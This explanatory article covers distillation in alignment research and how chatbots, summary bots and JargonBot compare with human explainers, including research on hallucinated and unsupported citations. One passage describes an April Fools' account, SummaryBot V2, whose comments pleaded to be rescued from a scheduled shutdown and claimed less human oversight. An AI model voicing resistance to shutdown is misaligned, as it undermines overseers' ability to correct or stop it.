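# Language models as explainers of alignment research, and what they do to the value of human distillation

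## What is distillation, and why did alignment researchers ask for more of it?

Distillation in AI alignment research is the work of digesting existing research and explaining it so that others understand it faster. AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers intend. Its literature consists of papers, forum posts, books, newsletters and talks, a good part of it on the discussion site LessWrong, and much of it is hard to follow even for people who work in the field. In the early 2020s several researchers therefore asked for distillers, people whose main contribution is explaining what others have found. Since 2023 some of this work has been done by language models, programs that learn to write from large quantities of text, including chatbots that search the alignment literature. How much that changes the value of a human distiller depends on what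 distillation involves and how well people were doing it before.

Some people in the field define distillation more strictly than others. *Distillation and pedagogy*, a LessWrong topic page, counts any process that makes a complex subject easier to understand. *The benefits of distillation in research*, a post on the same site, requires the writer to reorganise existing ideas into a new perspective. A faithful paraphrase in plainer words would meet only the first definition.

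Machine-learning engineers use "distillation" for something unrelated. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton and colleagues (2015) trained a small model to imitate a large model or a group of models working together. The small model learns from the probabilities that the large one assigns to each possible answer. If the large model gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a dog and a 9% chance of showing a wolf, the 9% indicates a resemblance to a wolf that the label "dog" alone leaves out. The result is a smaller program that is easier to deploy, whereas distillation in the alignment sense produces an explanation for people to use.

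### Research debt

The alignment community took much of its case for distillation from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay about research in general. It compares badly explained research to what programmers call technical debt, the extra work that hastily written software creates for everyone who works on it later. Research debt is the understanding that a field fails to pass on because its ideas stay badly explained, half digested or stuck in clumsy notation, so newcomers have to struggle to reach it themselves. Olah and Carter thought the worst of it was that researchers regard this struggle as normal, even as a rite of passage, and take mediocre explanations for the best that anyone could write.

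Their central argument is a piece of arithmetic. An explainer can work hard so that the audience need not, or do the minimum and leave the audience to work it out. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another, each person's effort is roughly

a + bN

where a is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. More work on a lowers b, and b is the term that N multiplies. Suppose that ten extra hours on an explanation save each reader fifteen minutes. The hours pay for themselves at the fortieth reader, and every reader after that is a gain. Olah's own blog posts had over 100,000 readers on average, so that one second saved per reader came to about 30 hours of human time.

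The same arithmetic limits how large a field can grow. If everyone reads everyone else, ten people have 90 explanations to understand between them, and a hundred people have 9,900. At some size they give up and specialise, and the field fragments. Olah and Carter offered no measurements of this. The multiplier is also only as large as the readership. Writing up a narrow theorem carefully for a few dozen specialists may take more time than it saves them, while a popular introduction saves its readers many times the effort that went into it.

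They argued that a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, so a field cannot leave the work to non-experts or to one heroic textbook writer. They also doubted that vanity or bad incentives explained the shortage. In their experience, plenty of people wanted to distil but had no career path, nowhere to learn and no recognition that their work contributed to research. The two launched an "ecosystem" of support around the online journal *Distill*, which went on hiatus in July 2021.

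### The call of 2022

Nine months later the theoretical alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Call For Distillers*, made the request specific to alignment. Many technical researchers in the field, he wrote, are "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their results, and even the competent ones lose time to it. One of his own posts, on two equivalent mathematical definitions of an abstraction, took about two months to explain after he had the rough maths, and he still did not think the explanation was very good. Olah and Carter had mostly counted the readers' time, and Wentworth added the time of the researcher, who could have spent those months on the next result.

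Wentworth described two jobs. An independent distiller reads published work and, without the original researcher's help, explains its motivation, its intended applications, the "key intuitive story" behind the argument, and how that story fits the applications. The independent distiller also comes up with new examples. Wentworth gave Rob Miles, who explains alignment arguments on YouTube, as an example, though he had a more technical audience in mind.

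An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and writes regular accounts of what they are thinking and why. This frees the researchers' time and lets outsiders see work in progress. It can also speed up the research, since a good example helps the person still developing the idea. Mark Xu had done this for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano and, as Wentworth understood it, aimed to do technical research himself later.

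For the adjunct, Wentworth expected the hardest step to be finding somebody to work with. Otherwise the rate-limiting skills, the ones whose scarcity holds everything else up, were these:

- inventing intuitive examples while reading or discussing a mathematical argument;
- extracting the core intuitive story from the mathematics;
- writing and drawing well enough to convey technical intuitions to a wider audience;
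- crossing most of the communication gap oneself, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to put in much effort.

An adjunct also needs to write decent things quickly and often, without perfectionism, and an independent distiller needs to do all this mostly alone. The list does not include shortening a text.

At about the same time, Abram Demski's *Job Offering* advertised a paid position helping to communicate Infrabayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and decide well. Standard Bayesian reasoning assumes that the true state of the world is among the hypotheses the agent can entertain, which is hardly possible for an agent that is itself a small part of that world. Infrabayesianism drops this assumption and still yields guarantees about the quality of decisions. A reader who commented on Wentworth's call had tried the posts on Infrabayesianism and "bounced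 off", and apparently enough other people had the same trouble to justify the job.

That reader also said it would have helped to repeat the motivation throughout, give an example for every significant point, and mark the key step in each proof. But writing that contained only motivation and examples did not satisfy them either, because they could not use it to put the idea into a program or adapt it to a new case.

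### Objections

Several commenters disliked the word "distillation". In chemistry, distillation removes the excess and leaves a concentrate, but a good explanation of a dense proof is usually longer than the proof, with diagrams, stories and the same point made in several ways. One commenter proposed "pedagogy". Another replied that pedagogy also covers how long a lecture should run before the break, and that "explainer" or "review" came closer. A third thought the task was more like "dilution & blending". The disagreement is partly about taste, but the word also matters in practice, because anyone who takes distillation to mean compression will judge a summary by how short it is.

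Others doubted that distilling is separate from original research. Researchers also read, get confused and slowly become less confused, though they may not write up how. And a person who sets out to explain a result may find that it is wrong, which is a research finding. One commenter suspected that people separate the two activities because they picture alignment as a kind of mathematics, where one person proves a theorem and another presents it better. Much of the field is conceptual alignment research, which proceeds mainly by argument, definition and mathematics, with no experiment that quickly settles who is right. It is hard to say where explaining stops and contributing starts in a running exchange of arguments. This seems the most serious of the objections. If it is right, an explainer who cannot judge the argument will sometimes pass on its mistakes in clearer prose.

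One commenter also warned that distilling can hurt a writer's reputation. They had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing for a personal blog, using livelier language and more examples and giving the author full credit. When they described the project on a forum for academics, several people told them that it amounted to plagiarism and that they were unfit for graduate school. Another commenter found this hard to reconcile with the academics they knew, and thought one sentence of credit at the top would nearly always be enough. The first commenter admitted that the word "publish" had misled people at first. This is one story from another field, but it fits Olah and Carter's complaint that distillation does not count as a contribution.

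### How good were the results?

Several distillation projects followed, some of them already in preparation when the call appeared. A student contest run from the University of California, Berkeley, drew 48 entries. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) introduced a six-week course taken in groups of three or four with a facilitator. SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, added distillation to its curriculum.

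A later review comment under *Call For Distillers* gives the fullest verdict on the wave of distillations. The reviewer wrote that some were great, but many "felt kinda meh", to the point where the word "distillation" in a title had become off-putting. Writing a distillation is a natural way to learn a subject, so most were written by learners, who are not yet good at it. Wentworth had asked for people who would invest in the skill, but contests and courses mostly produced distillations rather than such people. The Berkeley organisers counted new recruits to the field among their contest's main benefits.

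*How to get people to produce more great exposition*, a post from May 2022, had predicted this result. It argued that almost nobody knows how to reliably explain things well, so encouragement and prize money would produce mediocre explanations. A university course can teach bright school students to stop writing terrible proofs, but no comparable course exists for their explanations, which are also terrible. The post favoured studying exposition as a science, supported by mentoring, money and encouragement. In the comments, one experienced writer said that most distillations in the community, including many of their own, had taught the person writing them something but were "completely useless for most other people". Wentworth also replied, broadly agreeing and conceding that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck.

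He was more hopeful about spotting the few good explainers, because their work is public and even non-specialists can read it. An explanation can seem to have worked when it has not, so he suggested having readers use what they think they have learned. Nobody appears to have run that test on the distillations of 2022. The contest judges scored entries relative to one another, so the scores are weak evidence of how much any entry helped a reader, and the harsher verdicts are the impressions of a few well-read people. Those impressions agree, though, and the human baseline they give for any comparison with machines is a small number of excellent explanations among many by beginners.

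### New ideas or better digestion?

The call for distillation was part of a dispute over whether alignment research lacked new ideas or had failed to digest the ones it had. People who wanted new ideas thought that none of the existing approaches looked like a full solution, and that the few experienced conceptual researchers tended to train newcomers in directions they already pursued. This view led to Refine, an incubator that took five people for three months in 2022 to develop research directions of their own. Others thought the field had not absorbed its existing work. A later index, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, complained of "nearly no ratchet" and no common knowledge of who was working on what, or why people had abandoned things. No one had data that could settle which problem was worse. *Disagreements about alignment* (2022) asked for both new research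 agendas and distillations that bring out the assumptions behind the current ones. The reason was that experiments could not easily settle disputes between agendas. In most sciences, rival theories predict different results and an experiment decides between them, but alignment agendas make claims about systems at least as capable as people across many domains. Those systems did not exist to be tested, and there might be no second attempt if the first one went wrong. Researchers disagreed about how much they could learn from tests on weaker systems. The less they can learn that way, the more they have to rely on examining assumptions on paper, which makes a clear statement of those assumptions more valuable.

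### The question about machines

Under a copy of Wentworth's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked when large language models could start doing distillation, especially of LessWrong's early essays. Another reader had just been discussing the same thing with friends and wondered whether anyone had trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on forum posts and had it try, but expected the result to be mostly entertaining. In the discussion of exposition that May, someone else suggested that a language model might one day teach people, once it was possible to guarantee that what it told them was true.

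That condition has proved hard to meet, and two kinds of error matter most for explanations. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, emphasize plausible falsehoods. They asked a model for a date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) emphasizes the link to the source, and counts summaries that are unfaithful to the document the model was given. A summary can therefore contain a hallucination even when the claim it reports is true, if it credits the claim to an author who never wrote it.

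Overgeneralisation is harder to notice. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) say that a summary overgeneralises when its conclusion is broader than the original text's. The summary may drop a qualifier such as "many" or "75%", turn what happened in one sample into a present-tense fact, or turn a finding that patients benefit from a therapy into advice to recommend it. Scientists and journalists also overgeneralise. In alignment writing, the lost qualification would often be an assumption. For example, a researcher might prove that agents behave in a certain way in an idealised environment, and the summary might say only that agents behave that way.

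## How do the tools that explain alignment writing work?

In early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that mostly helps junior researchers enter the field, set out to build language-model tools for alignment research. One would summarise existing work, another would expand a rough outline into a full forum post, and another would suggest counterexamples and objections. In March the team asked researchers what would help them. Twenty-two replied, and the team used GPT-3 to extract the key points from their longer answers.

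The respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming. They wanted summaries because there was too much to read. Many also strongly agreed that it would help to have an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher comment on their drafts. They were less interested in a copy of the forum on which GPT wrote the posts and comments. The team had told them to assume that every tool worked, so their answers show what they wanted rather than how much they trusted the models of the time.

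Some replies described research debt from the reader's side. One respondent got little out of other people's writing and thought that having someone sit down with them and explain everything would work much better. They also wanted to know when someone had already had the same idea under a different name. Another respondent skipped most forum posts and doubted that tools for large bodies of literature would speed up alignment much, because the bottleneck might be understanding the half-formed ideas of a few people. Search tools can't help with an idea that its owner hasn't written down, which is the argument for Wentworth's adjunct distiller.

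### The collection of texts

In June 2022, Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) released the Alignment Research Dataset, which they had assembled during the same camp. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* describes the dataset, which gathered papers, forum posts, newsletters, books and transcripts of talks into one download. They hoped others would use it to build a semantic search service, which would match the meaning of a query even where the wording differed. The team was also working towards GPT models with extra training on alignment texts. One reader was curious how well such a model would summarise new blog posts, but guessed it would do badly and had not bothered to try.

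The first analysis of the dataset shows how a gap in a collection can be mistaken for a trend in the field. When Kirchner and colleagues counted papers by year, the number of alignment papers on the main computer-science preprint server seemed to decline after 2020. They suspected that their method had caused this, because they had started from a bibliography of early 2020 and added to it by hand. So they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers that alignment papers cite, ran it over the server's AI section, and kept everything that scored above 75%. With those papers added, the decline became a rapid rise. A chatbot that answers only from a collection has the same weakness. Its answers leave out the argument of any paper that nobody added, and its users have no chart that might lead them to suspect a gap.

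Under the dataset's announcement, one member of Kirchner's team mentioned that they were considering attaching human-written distillations to the original works, for example to the report on eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting a model to report what it knows). A search for the report would then also have returned other people's explanations of it.

Volunteers at AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety, later took over the collection. By May 2025 their *AI Alignment Research Dataset* held 14,271 documents, including blogs, course readings, the site's own answers and videos by Rob Miles. It had a field for summaries but none for distillations. The volunteers warn people who train models on the data that its LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. This imbalance also affects search, because a chatbot can only retrieve views that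 are in the collection, in roughly the proportions found there.

### From question to cited answer

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may include very little about a narrow research agenda. In retrieval-augmented generation, a technique from 2020, software finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them.

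In spring 2023, a LessWrong user offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could take newcomers through common misunderstandings about alignment. Several people built one, and the slides for the April 2023 presentation *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* list five demonstrations. Three students at McGill University built one of these, AlignmentSearch, and explained how they made it. It works in five steps.

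1. The software cuts every document into passages of around 220 tokens plus some padding. A token is a word or part of a word, so a passage runs to perhaps 165 words. Each passage carries its author and title. Someone who asks for Paul Christiano's view of interpretability research can therefore find passages in which he discusses it without mentioning himself.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Doing this for the whole collection, 1.2 gigabytes of text, cost the students about $50.
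3. When somebody asks a question, the same model turns the question into a list of numbers, and the software looks for the passages whose lists are nearest to it.
4. The software writes a prompt containing those passages, the question and instructions on how to cite. For a follow-up question it adds the user's last four questions and the previous answer.
5. ChatGPT writes an answer with links to the passages, which the students described as something between summary and synthesis.

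The usual measure of nearness in the third step is cosine similarity. If q is the embedding of the question and p the embedding of a passage, each a list of n numbers, then

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

Each list can be pictured as an arrow. The formula gives the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the arrows' lengths stops a passage from scoring well merely because its numbers are large.

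Real embeddings are long. Kirchner and colleagues used 768 numbers for the title and abstract of each article, and no single number has a meaning a person could name. This invented example uses only two. The first number measures how much a text concerns switching machines off, and the second measures how much it concerns idealised mathematical agents. The question "Will an advanced agent resist being switched off?" has the embedding (3, 1). The collection holds three passages, A, B and C, and A and C come from the same post.

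| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| A. "An agent of this kind will resist being switched off." | (4, 2) | 0.99 |
| B. A report on emergency stop buttons for factory robots | (2, 0) | 0.95 |
| C. "Suppose that the agent has a perfect model of its environment." | (1, 3) | 0.60 |

For passage A, the calculation is (3×4 + 1×2) / (√10 × √20), or 14 / 14.14, which is 0.99. If the software keeps the two nearest passages, the model receives the conclusion and the passage about factory robots, but not the assumption on which the conclusion depends. It could easily write that advanced agents resist being switched off, with a correct link to the post. That would be an overgeneralisation, which the model could not avoid without the missing assumption.

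### Where meaning gets lost

Passage C goes missing because the first step cuts the text into pieces, which is a particular problem for alignment writing. A news article can often be understood in pieces. In a conceptual argument, the definition of a term tends to come early, an assumption some paragraphs later and the conclusion near the end, so no 165-word passage contains all of it. A phrase like "this kind of agent" is unclear without the definition. Padding helps when a cut falls in the middle of a thought, but it doesn't recover an assumption stated two pages away.

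Embeddings also lose information, though they are good at matching a description to a name. The students found that they could enter a description of a cognitive bias and get back its name, which is close to what the survey respondent with the renamed ideas had wanted. But a passage that defends a claim and one that attacks it share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings may be close together. That similarity is little help in telling which passage is right, or whether the attack came later and persuaded the original author.

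The students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma, the score from readers' votes, from the chatbot's sources to reduce the chance of it "parroting back foolishness". They also planned to favour the questions and answers that volunteers had already written for newcomers. Both choices are sensible, though votes measure whether readers liked a post, which is a rough guide to whether its argument holds. Their copy of the dataset ended in June 2022, ten months before the launch, so it lacked newer work.

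Even when the model has the right passages, it can make mistakes in writing the answer. It can combine one author's premise with another's conclusion and produce a position that neither holds. It can also link a sentence to a passage that does not support it. The students described their citations as accurate, but a link shows only that the passage exists, so someone still has to read the passage to check whether it supports the sentence.

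### How good were AlignmentSearch's answers?

The students reported a "massive boost" in quality over ChatGPT without a specialised prompt. They also thought the results were as good as or better than those from Microsoft's Bing search and from GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model. They called this a qualitative observation and gave no list of test questions, scores or account of who judged the answers. People who test their own chatbot also tend to ask questions they know the collection covers.

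One reader tried the tool for a few minutes and posted its answer to the question of why people think AI is an existential risk. The answer began with a superintelligent system that improves itself and might turn humans into paper clips. It also included the point that some people find the problem too vague or unlikely to outweigh other problems, with the same source cited for both points. The next part covered the need for technical safety research, defined as "quality research aimed at long-term outcomes that are reliably beneficial".

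None of this is quite a hallucination, and each sentence looks like something an alignment text might contain, but the answer lacks the reasoning. It gives the paper clip example without explaining why a capable system might pursue a goal that harms people, or why its makers could not simply correct it, which a newcomer would want to know. Wentworth lists finding the core intuitive story among a distiller's skills, and the answer does not include one.

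The reader concluded that the tool had trouble with basic questions. The students agreed that it sometimes did, but said they saw fewer such errors with the full dataset, which the public site was not yet using. They thought the problem was very solvable. One idea was to have a model draft an imaginary answer and then search for passages that resemble it, because a question often doesn't resemble the text that answers it. They also wanted readers to vote on answers so that they could compare prompts. A single bad answer is weak evidence of a chatbot's average quality, but it is hard to weigh against the improvement the students reported because they gave no measurements.

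### The AISafety.info chatbot

AlignmentSearch did not last long as a separate site. Its access key to OpenAI's model stopped working, and its makers sent visitors to the chatbot at AISafety.info, where volunteers had built on AlignmentSearch. In December 2023, the volunteers presented their version as a very early prototype on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money.

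The basic method was the same. The volunteers had trimmed and updated the dataset, preferring quality to quantity, and had set it up to fetch new articles regularly. Readers could choose between three levels of answer, which used the same passages and differed only in the instructions given to the model. Choosing a simpler level therefore changed the wording but could not bring in a better introductory source.

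People wrote two parts of what the reader saw. The first was a glossary of common jargon, such as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Hovering over a term in an answer brought up a one-sentence definition that a volunteer had written. The second was a set of suggested follow-up questions with answers by human contributors, on a darker background to set them apart from the generated text. At that time the model always gave the first answer, and the human explanations came afterwards.

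That order has since changed. By March 2026, according to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot served a human-written answer whenever the site had one that matched, and generated an answer only when it did not. The page warns that generated answers will "sometimes hallucinate/confabulate/make stuff up" and tells readers in doubt to check the sources. The site gives no reason for the change, but people who have run such a tool for years now put a human's explanation ahead of the model's when they have both.

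Checking the sources is reasonable advice, but it moves the work onto readers, where Olah and Carter's arithmetic makes the total effort largest. A volunteer who checks an answer before publishing it does so once, while each careful reader of a generated answer has to repeat the check. Newcomers are also the least able to tell whether a dense forum post supports a sentence.

It is unclear how active the project is in late 2026. The site still presented the chatbot as working in March 2026. In November 2025, the code page of Stampy, the volunteer project behind it, listed the chatbot and the dataset among its nine repositories. There appear to be no public figures on how many people use the chatbot, or how often. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether other tools had superseded it but got no visible reply.

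### What general assistants changed

When students launched AlignmentSearch, they asked whether it was just a worse Bing, and answered that it was a highly specialised Bing with a slightly weaker model. That was a decent defence in 2023, when ordinary chatbots often had no access to sources. But the students had to fill so much of the limited prompt space with passages that they said a full conversation would never be possible.

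General assistants have since closed much of that gap. They search the web and link to what they find, so citations no longer set a specialised tool apart. They also accept far longer inputs, so somebody who wants to understand one difficult post can give an assistant the whole text, including the definition on the first page and the assumption in the middle. In the example above, the model would then see passage C. It might still leave out the assumption, but the error would be in its summary rather than in the search.

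Even models that accept long inputs need search. The May 2025 dataset is about 470 megabytes, or over 100 million tokens at roughly four characters per token. A model that could take in a million tokens at once would hold about 1% of it, so something has to select what the model reads. When a general assistant searches the web, a search engine makes that selection. If the assistant sees only extracts from the results, the problems caused by splitting up arguments return.

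The advantages a specialised chatbot can still offer come mostly from people, who select its sources, write its glossary and check its answers. This work helps a newcomer who cannot yet tell a well-regarded argument from an eccentric one, but it helps less if a researcher already knows which paper they want explained. Nobody seems to have compared the AISafety.info chatbot with a current general assistant on the same questions, so it is unclear how much the selected sources improve its answers.

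### Summaries that arrive unasked

Chatbots answer readers' questions, while other tools publish summaries without being prompted. These summaries mainly help people decide what to read.

A person wrote weekly summaries of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong before a model did. *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022) began a series covering popular posts, those with more than 40 karma, because too much was appearing on the two forums for people to keep up. The series grew out of its writer's job summarising Peter Wildeford's weekly reading at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A machine version, *GPT-powered EA/LW weekly summary*, followed in 2023, and one reader welcomed it because they "very much miss the weekly summaries". For that reader, at least, the model seems to have replaced human summaries that had already stopped.

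The first issue got authors' names wrong, apparently because the software took them from web addresses, and it left out co-authors. These mistakes came from the code around the model. A reader suggested a prominent warning that the summaries might be inaccurate or misplace the emphasis, and that they skipped the middle of long posts. The makers agreed to add a disclaimer about accuracy. The same reader found the prose dry and proposed that each summary say outright who would benefit from reading the post. Helping readers choose what to read is probably the better goal for a weekly digest, since a slightly wrong summary can still send the right person to the original.

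A LessWrong account called gpt4_summaries ran a more open experiment, posting GPT-4's summaries as comments under the original posts and asking readers to vote separately on whether each summary was useful and whether it was correct. Separating the votes was a good idea, because a summary can seem useful and still be wrong. People who had just read the post were also well placed to judge. When a post was too long for the model, GPT-4 summarised it in parts and then summarised those summaries, so a qualification lost in the first round could not be recovered in the second. The account's operator warned that one such summary was probably especially bad, because the model had not used the images and the post covered more than one topic. Another summary, of a post on how well GPT-4 understood a Canadian media bill, got the reply "Not a bad summary."

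The Effective Altruism Forum turned the idea into a permanent feature called SummaryBot, which posts comments on behalf of the forum's team. Each comment has a one-sentence "executive summary" and a list of key points, and ends with an invitation to report problems. One of its summaries includes a claim from November 2025, so it was still posting after that month.

SummaryBot's summary of a post about how much to pay for reductions in existential risk gives a "tentative" minimum of about $5.4 million for each basis point, or 0.01%, of risk removed. The figure is based on the idea that the community should be willing to spend everything it has if that would eliminate the risk. The summary keeps the author's hedge and basic reasoning, but the calculation must divide a total sum of money by a total amount of risk, and the summary omits both numbers. Readers have enough information to decide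 whether to open the post, but not enough to check the figure, see how it would change if the risk were half as large, or argue with the post.

A later account, SummaryBot V2, was evidently an April Fools' joke. It announced that it was running a new model "with less human oversight", and its comments mixed summaries with pleas to be rescued from a shutdown at 5 p.m. The posts it covered included a job board's conversion to bird listings and a proposal to breed shorter trees so that the fruit would hang lower. The account is no evidence that the forum relaxed its checks on the real bot.

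### Feeds and a wiki

Sorting becomes more important as the number of papers grows. *The Guardrail*, a website that one developer built to avoid scanning hundreds of abstracts by hand, collects new preprints every day. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model judges whether each is relevant to AI safety, files it under one of ten areas with more specific tags, and condenses its abstract, itself a summary, into a sentence or two. The developer says that the model's judgement is imperfect but catches most things. Readers can spot an error in a summary by opening the paper, but they cannot tell from the site which papers the model has wrongly rejected, because those papers do not appear there.

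Alignment Research Feed offers a personalised list of papers and posts, each with a one-sentence blurb. The blurbs have no byline of their own, so readers can't tell from an entry whether a person or a model wrote its blurb. The blurbs vary in quality. One, for a method of spotting early signs that a model is learning to cheat its training process, includes the caveat that the method's absolute estimates are unreliable early in training, a kind of qualification that summaries tend to omit. Another covers an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI* about automated alignment research, a safety study of a Chinese model, and a number format for efficient computing. The blurb joins these in a single sentence about progress and divergence, as if the newsletter had made one argument.

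The Longterm Wiki has a more practical aim. Its *About This Wiki* page describes it as a tool for funders, researchers and policymakers deciding where the next dollar or hour of research should go. These readers need comparisons and judgements of importance more than explanations of single papers. The wiki covers risks, interventions and organisations, and lists Stampy and Arbital, an earlier explanatory website, among the projects its developers have tried to learn from. It is unconfirmed whether models write the entries, so the wiki is poor evidence either way about machine distillation.

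### JargonBot

*JargonBot Beta Test* describes a feature LessWrong introduced in late 2024 that defines technical terms inside a post rather than summarizing it. Whenever an author with at least 100 karma saved a draft, the site sent the text to a language model. The model picked out terms that readers might not know, drafted an explanation of each, and estimated which were useful enough to include. The author could then approve, edit or ignore the explanations.

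By default, readers saw only the definitions that the author had approved, each labeled as written by a person, a model or both. Readers could turn on the unapproved definitions after seeing the warning "Enable AI slop that the author doesn't necessarily endorse." ("Slop" is a common insult for low-quality machine text.) The developers stopped automatically generating definitions for drafts after a commenter in the first discussion pointed out that some drafts are private and that their authors may not trust AI companies with them.

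Some of the developer's colleagues saw little need for the feature because they were happy to ask an assistant what a word meant. The developer thought speed mattered, because asking an assistant takes five or ten seconds and interrupts the reading, while hovering over a word takes less than a second. The developer also said that a dense technical post could take five to ten hours to understand well enough to recommend to the site's readers, so even a modest saving would help.

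The early definitions were uneven. The demonstration used a post on Infrabayesianism, and the developer admitted that its author, Vanessa Kosoy, had not yet checked the definitions. The model defined "Bayesian reinforcement learning" as an approach that combines Bayesian inference with reinforcement learning, which one reader found hilariously redundant. Another complained about "ultracontribution", which the model had defined as a mathematical object representing uncertainty over probability. That definition gives the object's purpose but doesn't explain what the object is. The developer thought models explained simple things well but were "not very good at thinking about how large concepts fit together". OpenAI's o1, then new, seemed close to managing this, and the developer thought better tools might be only six months away. These early definitions are a poor guide to what models can do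 in 2026.

A second objection applies however good the definitions are. One reader did not want machine text added to anybody's post without the author's knowledge and consent. The reader granted that people can question an assistant in another window, but then they know where the answer came from. A definition that pops up among an author's words is easier to mistake for the author's. The reader also asked who would be responsible for a wrong definition, and called a model's words "news from nowhere" because nobody's reputation depends on them.

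The developer replied that the LessWrong team would take responsibility, and that the developer personally would take the most. The critic thought this covered the decision to build the feature but not the individual sentences, because no one stands behind a definition unless an author approves it. This distinction seems right, since vouching means that a named person stands behind a text and can be questioned about it, and a developer who has never read a definition cannot explain why it is written as it is.

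Having the author approve each definition therefore answers the objection, but it takes the author's time. JargonBot writes the first draft, and the author still has to decide whether it is true. Another commenter pointed out that definitions written by the author would be better still, because an author's choice of words also conveys the intuition behind a term. That would take time too, and the developer already worried that authors would approve too few terms for readers with moderate experience.

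## How accurate are machine summaries of research?

If a model's explanations were nearly always right, nobody would need to approve them one at a time. But a summary can be wrong in several ways, and some are much easier to notice than others. Take the earlier example of a post about an idealised agent that resists being switched off, and suppose the post also shows that a small change to the agent's design removes the resistance. A model that explains the post could make any of these mistakes:

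- It cites a post that does not exist (an invented source).
- It links to a real text about something else, such as emergency stop buttons in factories (an unsupported claim).
- It writes that advanced agents resist being switched off (an overgeneralisation).
- It reports the resistance correctly and leaves out the change that removes it (an omission).

Citations help a reader catch invented sources and unsupported claims. The reader can spot a dead link in seconds and can check a live one for the sentence that is supposed to support the claim. Overgeneralisation is harder to catch this way, because the reader finds a supporting sentence and has to notice that the summary dropped a qualifier such as "idealised". Omissions have no citation to check, so the reader can find them only by reading the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

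### Invented sources

In 2024, invented sources were the most conspicuous problem. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer questions about scientific literature from memory and list the papers they relied on. GPT-4o invented about 79% of the computer science papers it listed and 95% of the biomedicine papers. The team's own system, OpenScholar, retrieves passages from 45 million open-access papers before it writes, and the version they checked invented none.

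Language models invent sources much less often when they search the web than when they work from memory. When Ai2 announced the journal publication of this work in *Now in Nature* (2026), it still wrote that general-purpose AI systems often invent sources, which was a fair description only of models working from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers from ten search-equipped models and research agents. (A research agent runs many searches and then writes a long report.) Between 3% and 13% of the links had apparently never existed, because they were dead and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of them. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

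A long list of links did not indicate quality. Google's agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 links per report, and 13.3% of them were invented, the highest rate of any agent. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per report, of which 3.5% were invented.

Rao and colleagues also wrote a short program that tests each link, and let three models use it to correct their own answers. Dead links fell below 1% for all three, with GPT-5.1 going from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model did worse because it kept proposing links that the program had just flagged. Running such a check nearly solves the problem of dead links, but it doesn't detect a made-up quotation or a wrong author on a page that exists.

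### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation's link can work even when the page doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use web search to write reports on questions from a set of 130. For each cited claim, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. Six of the models scored as follows.

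| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. When Onweller and colleagues let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the pages stayed on topic. They suspect that a model given too many passages mixes up which fact came from which source.

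A claim failed if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure, so these figures don't mean that half of what the models wrote was false. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been intended to support. The judge was a language model, which the team had calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions.

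Model judges are not very good at deciding whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight of them on deliberately hard cases and found F1 scores from 0.65 to 0.75 on this task, with differences between judges that were within the noise. F1 combines the share of supported claims a judge finds with the share of its "supported" verdicts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A gap of a few points in a table like the one above therefore means little, but the gap between "on the topic" and "supports the claim" is too large for judge error alone to explain.

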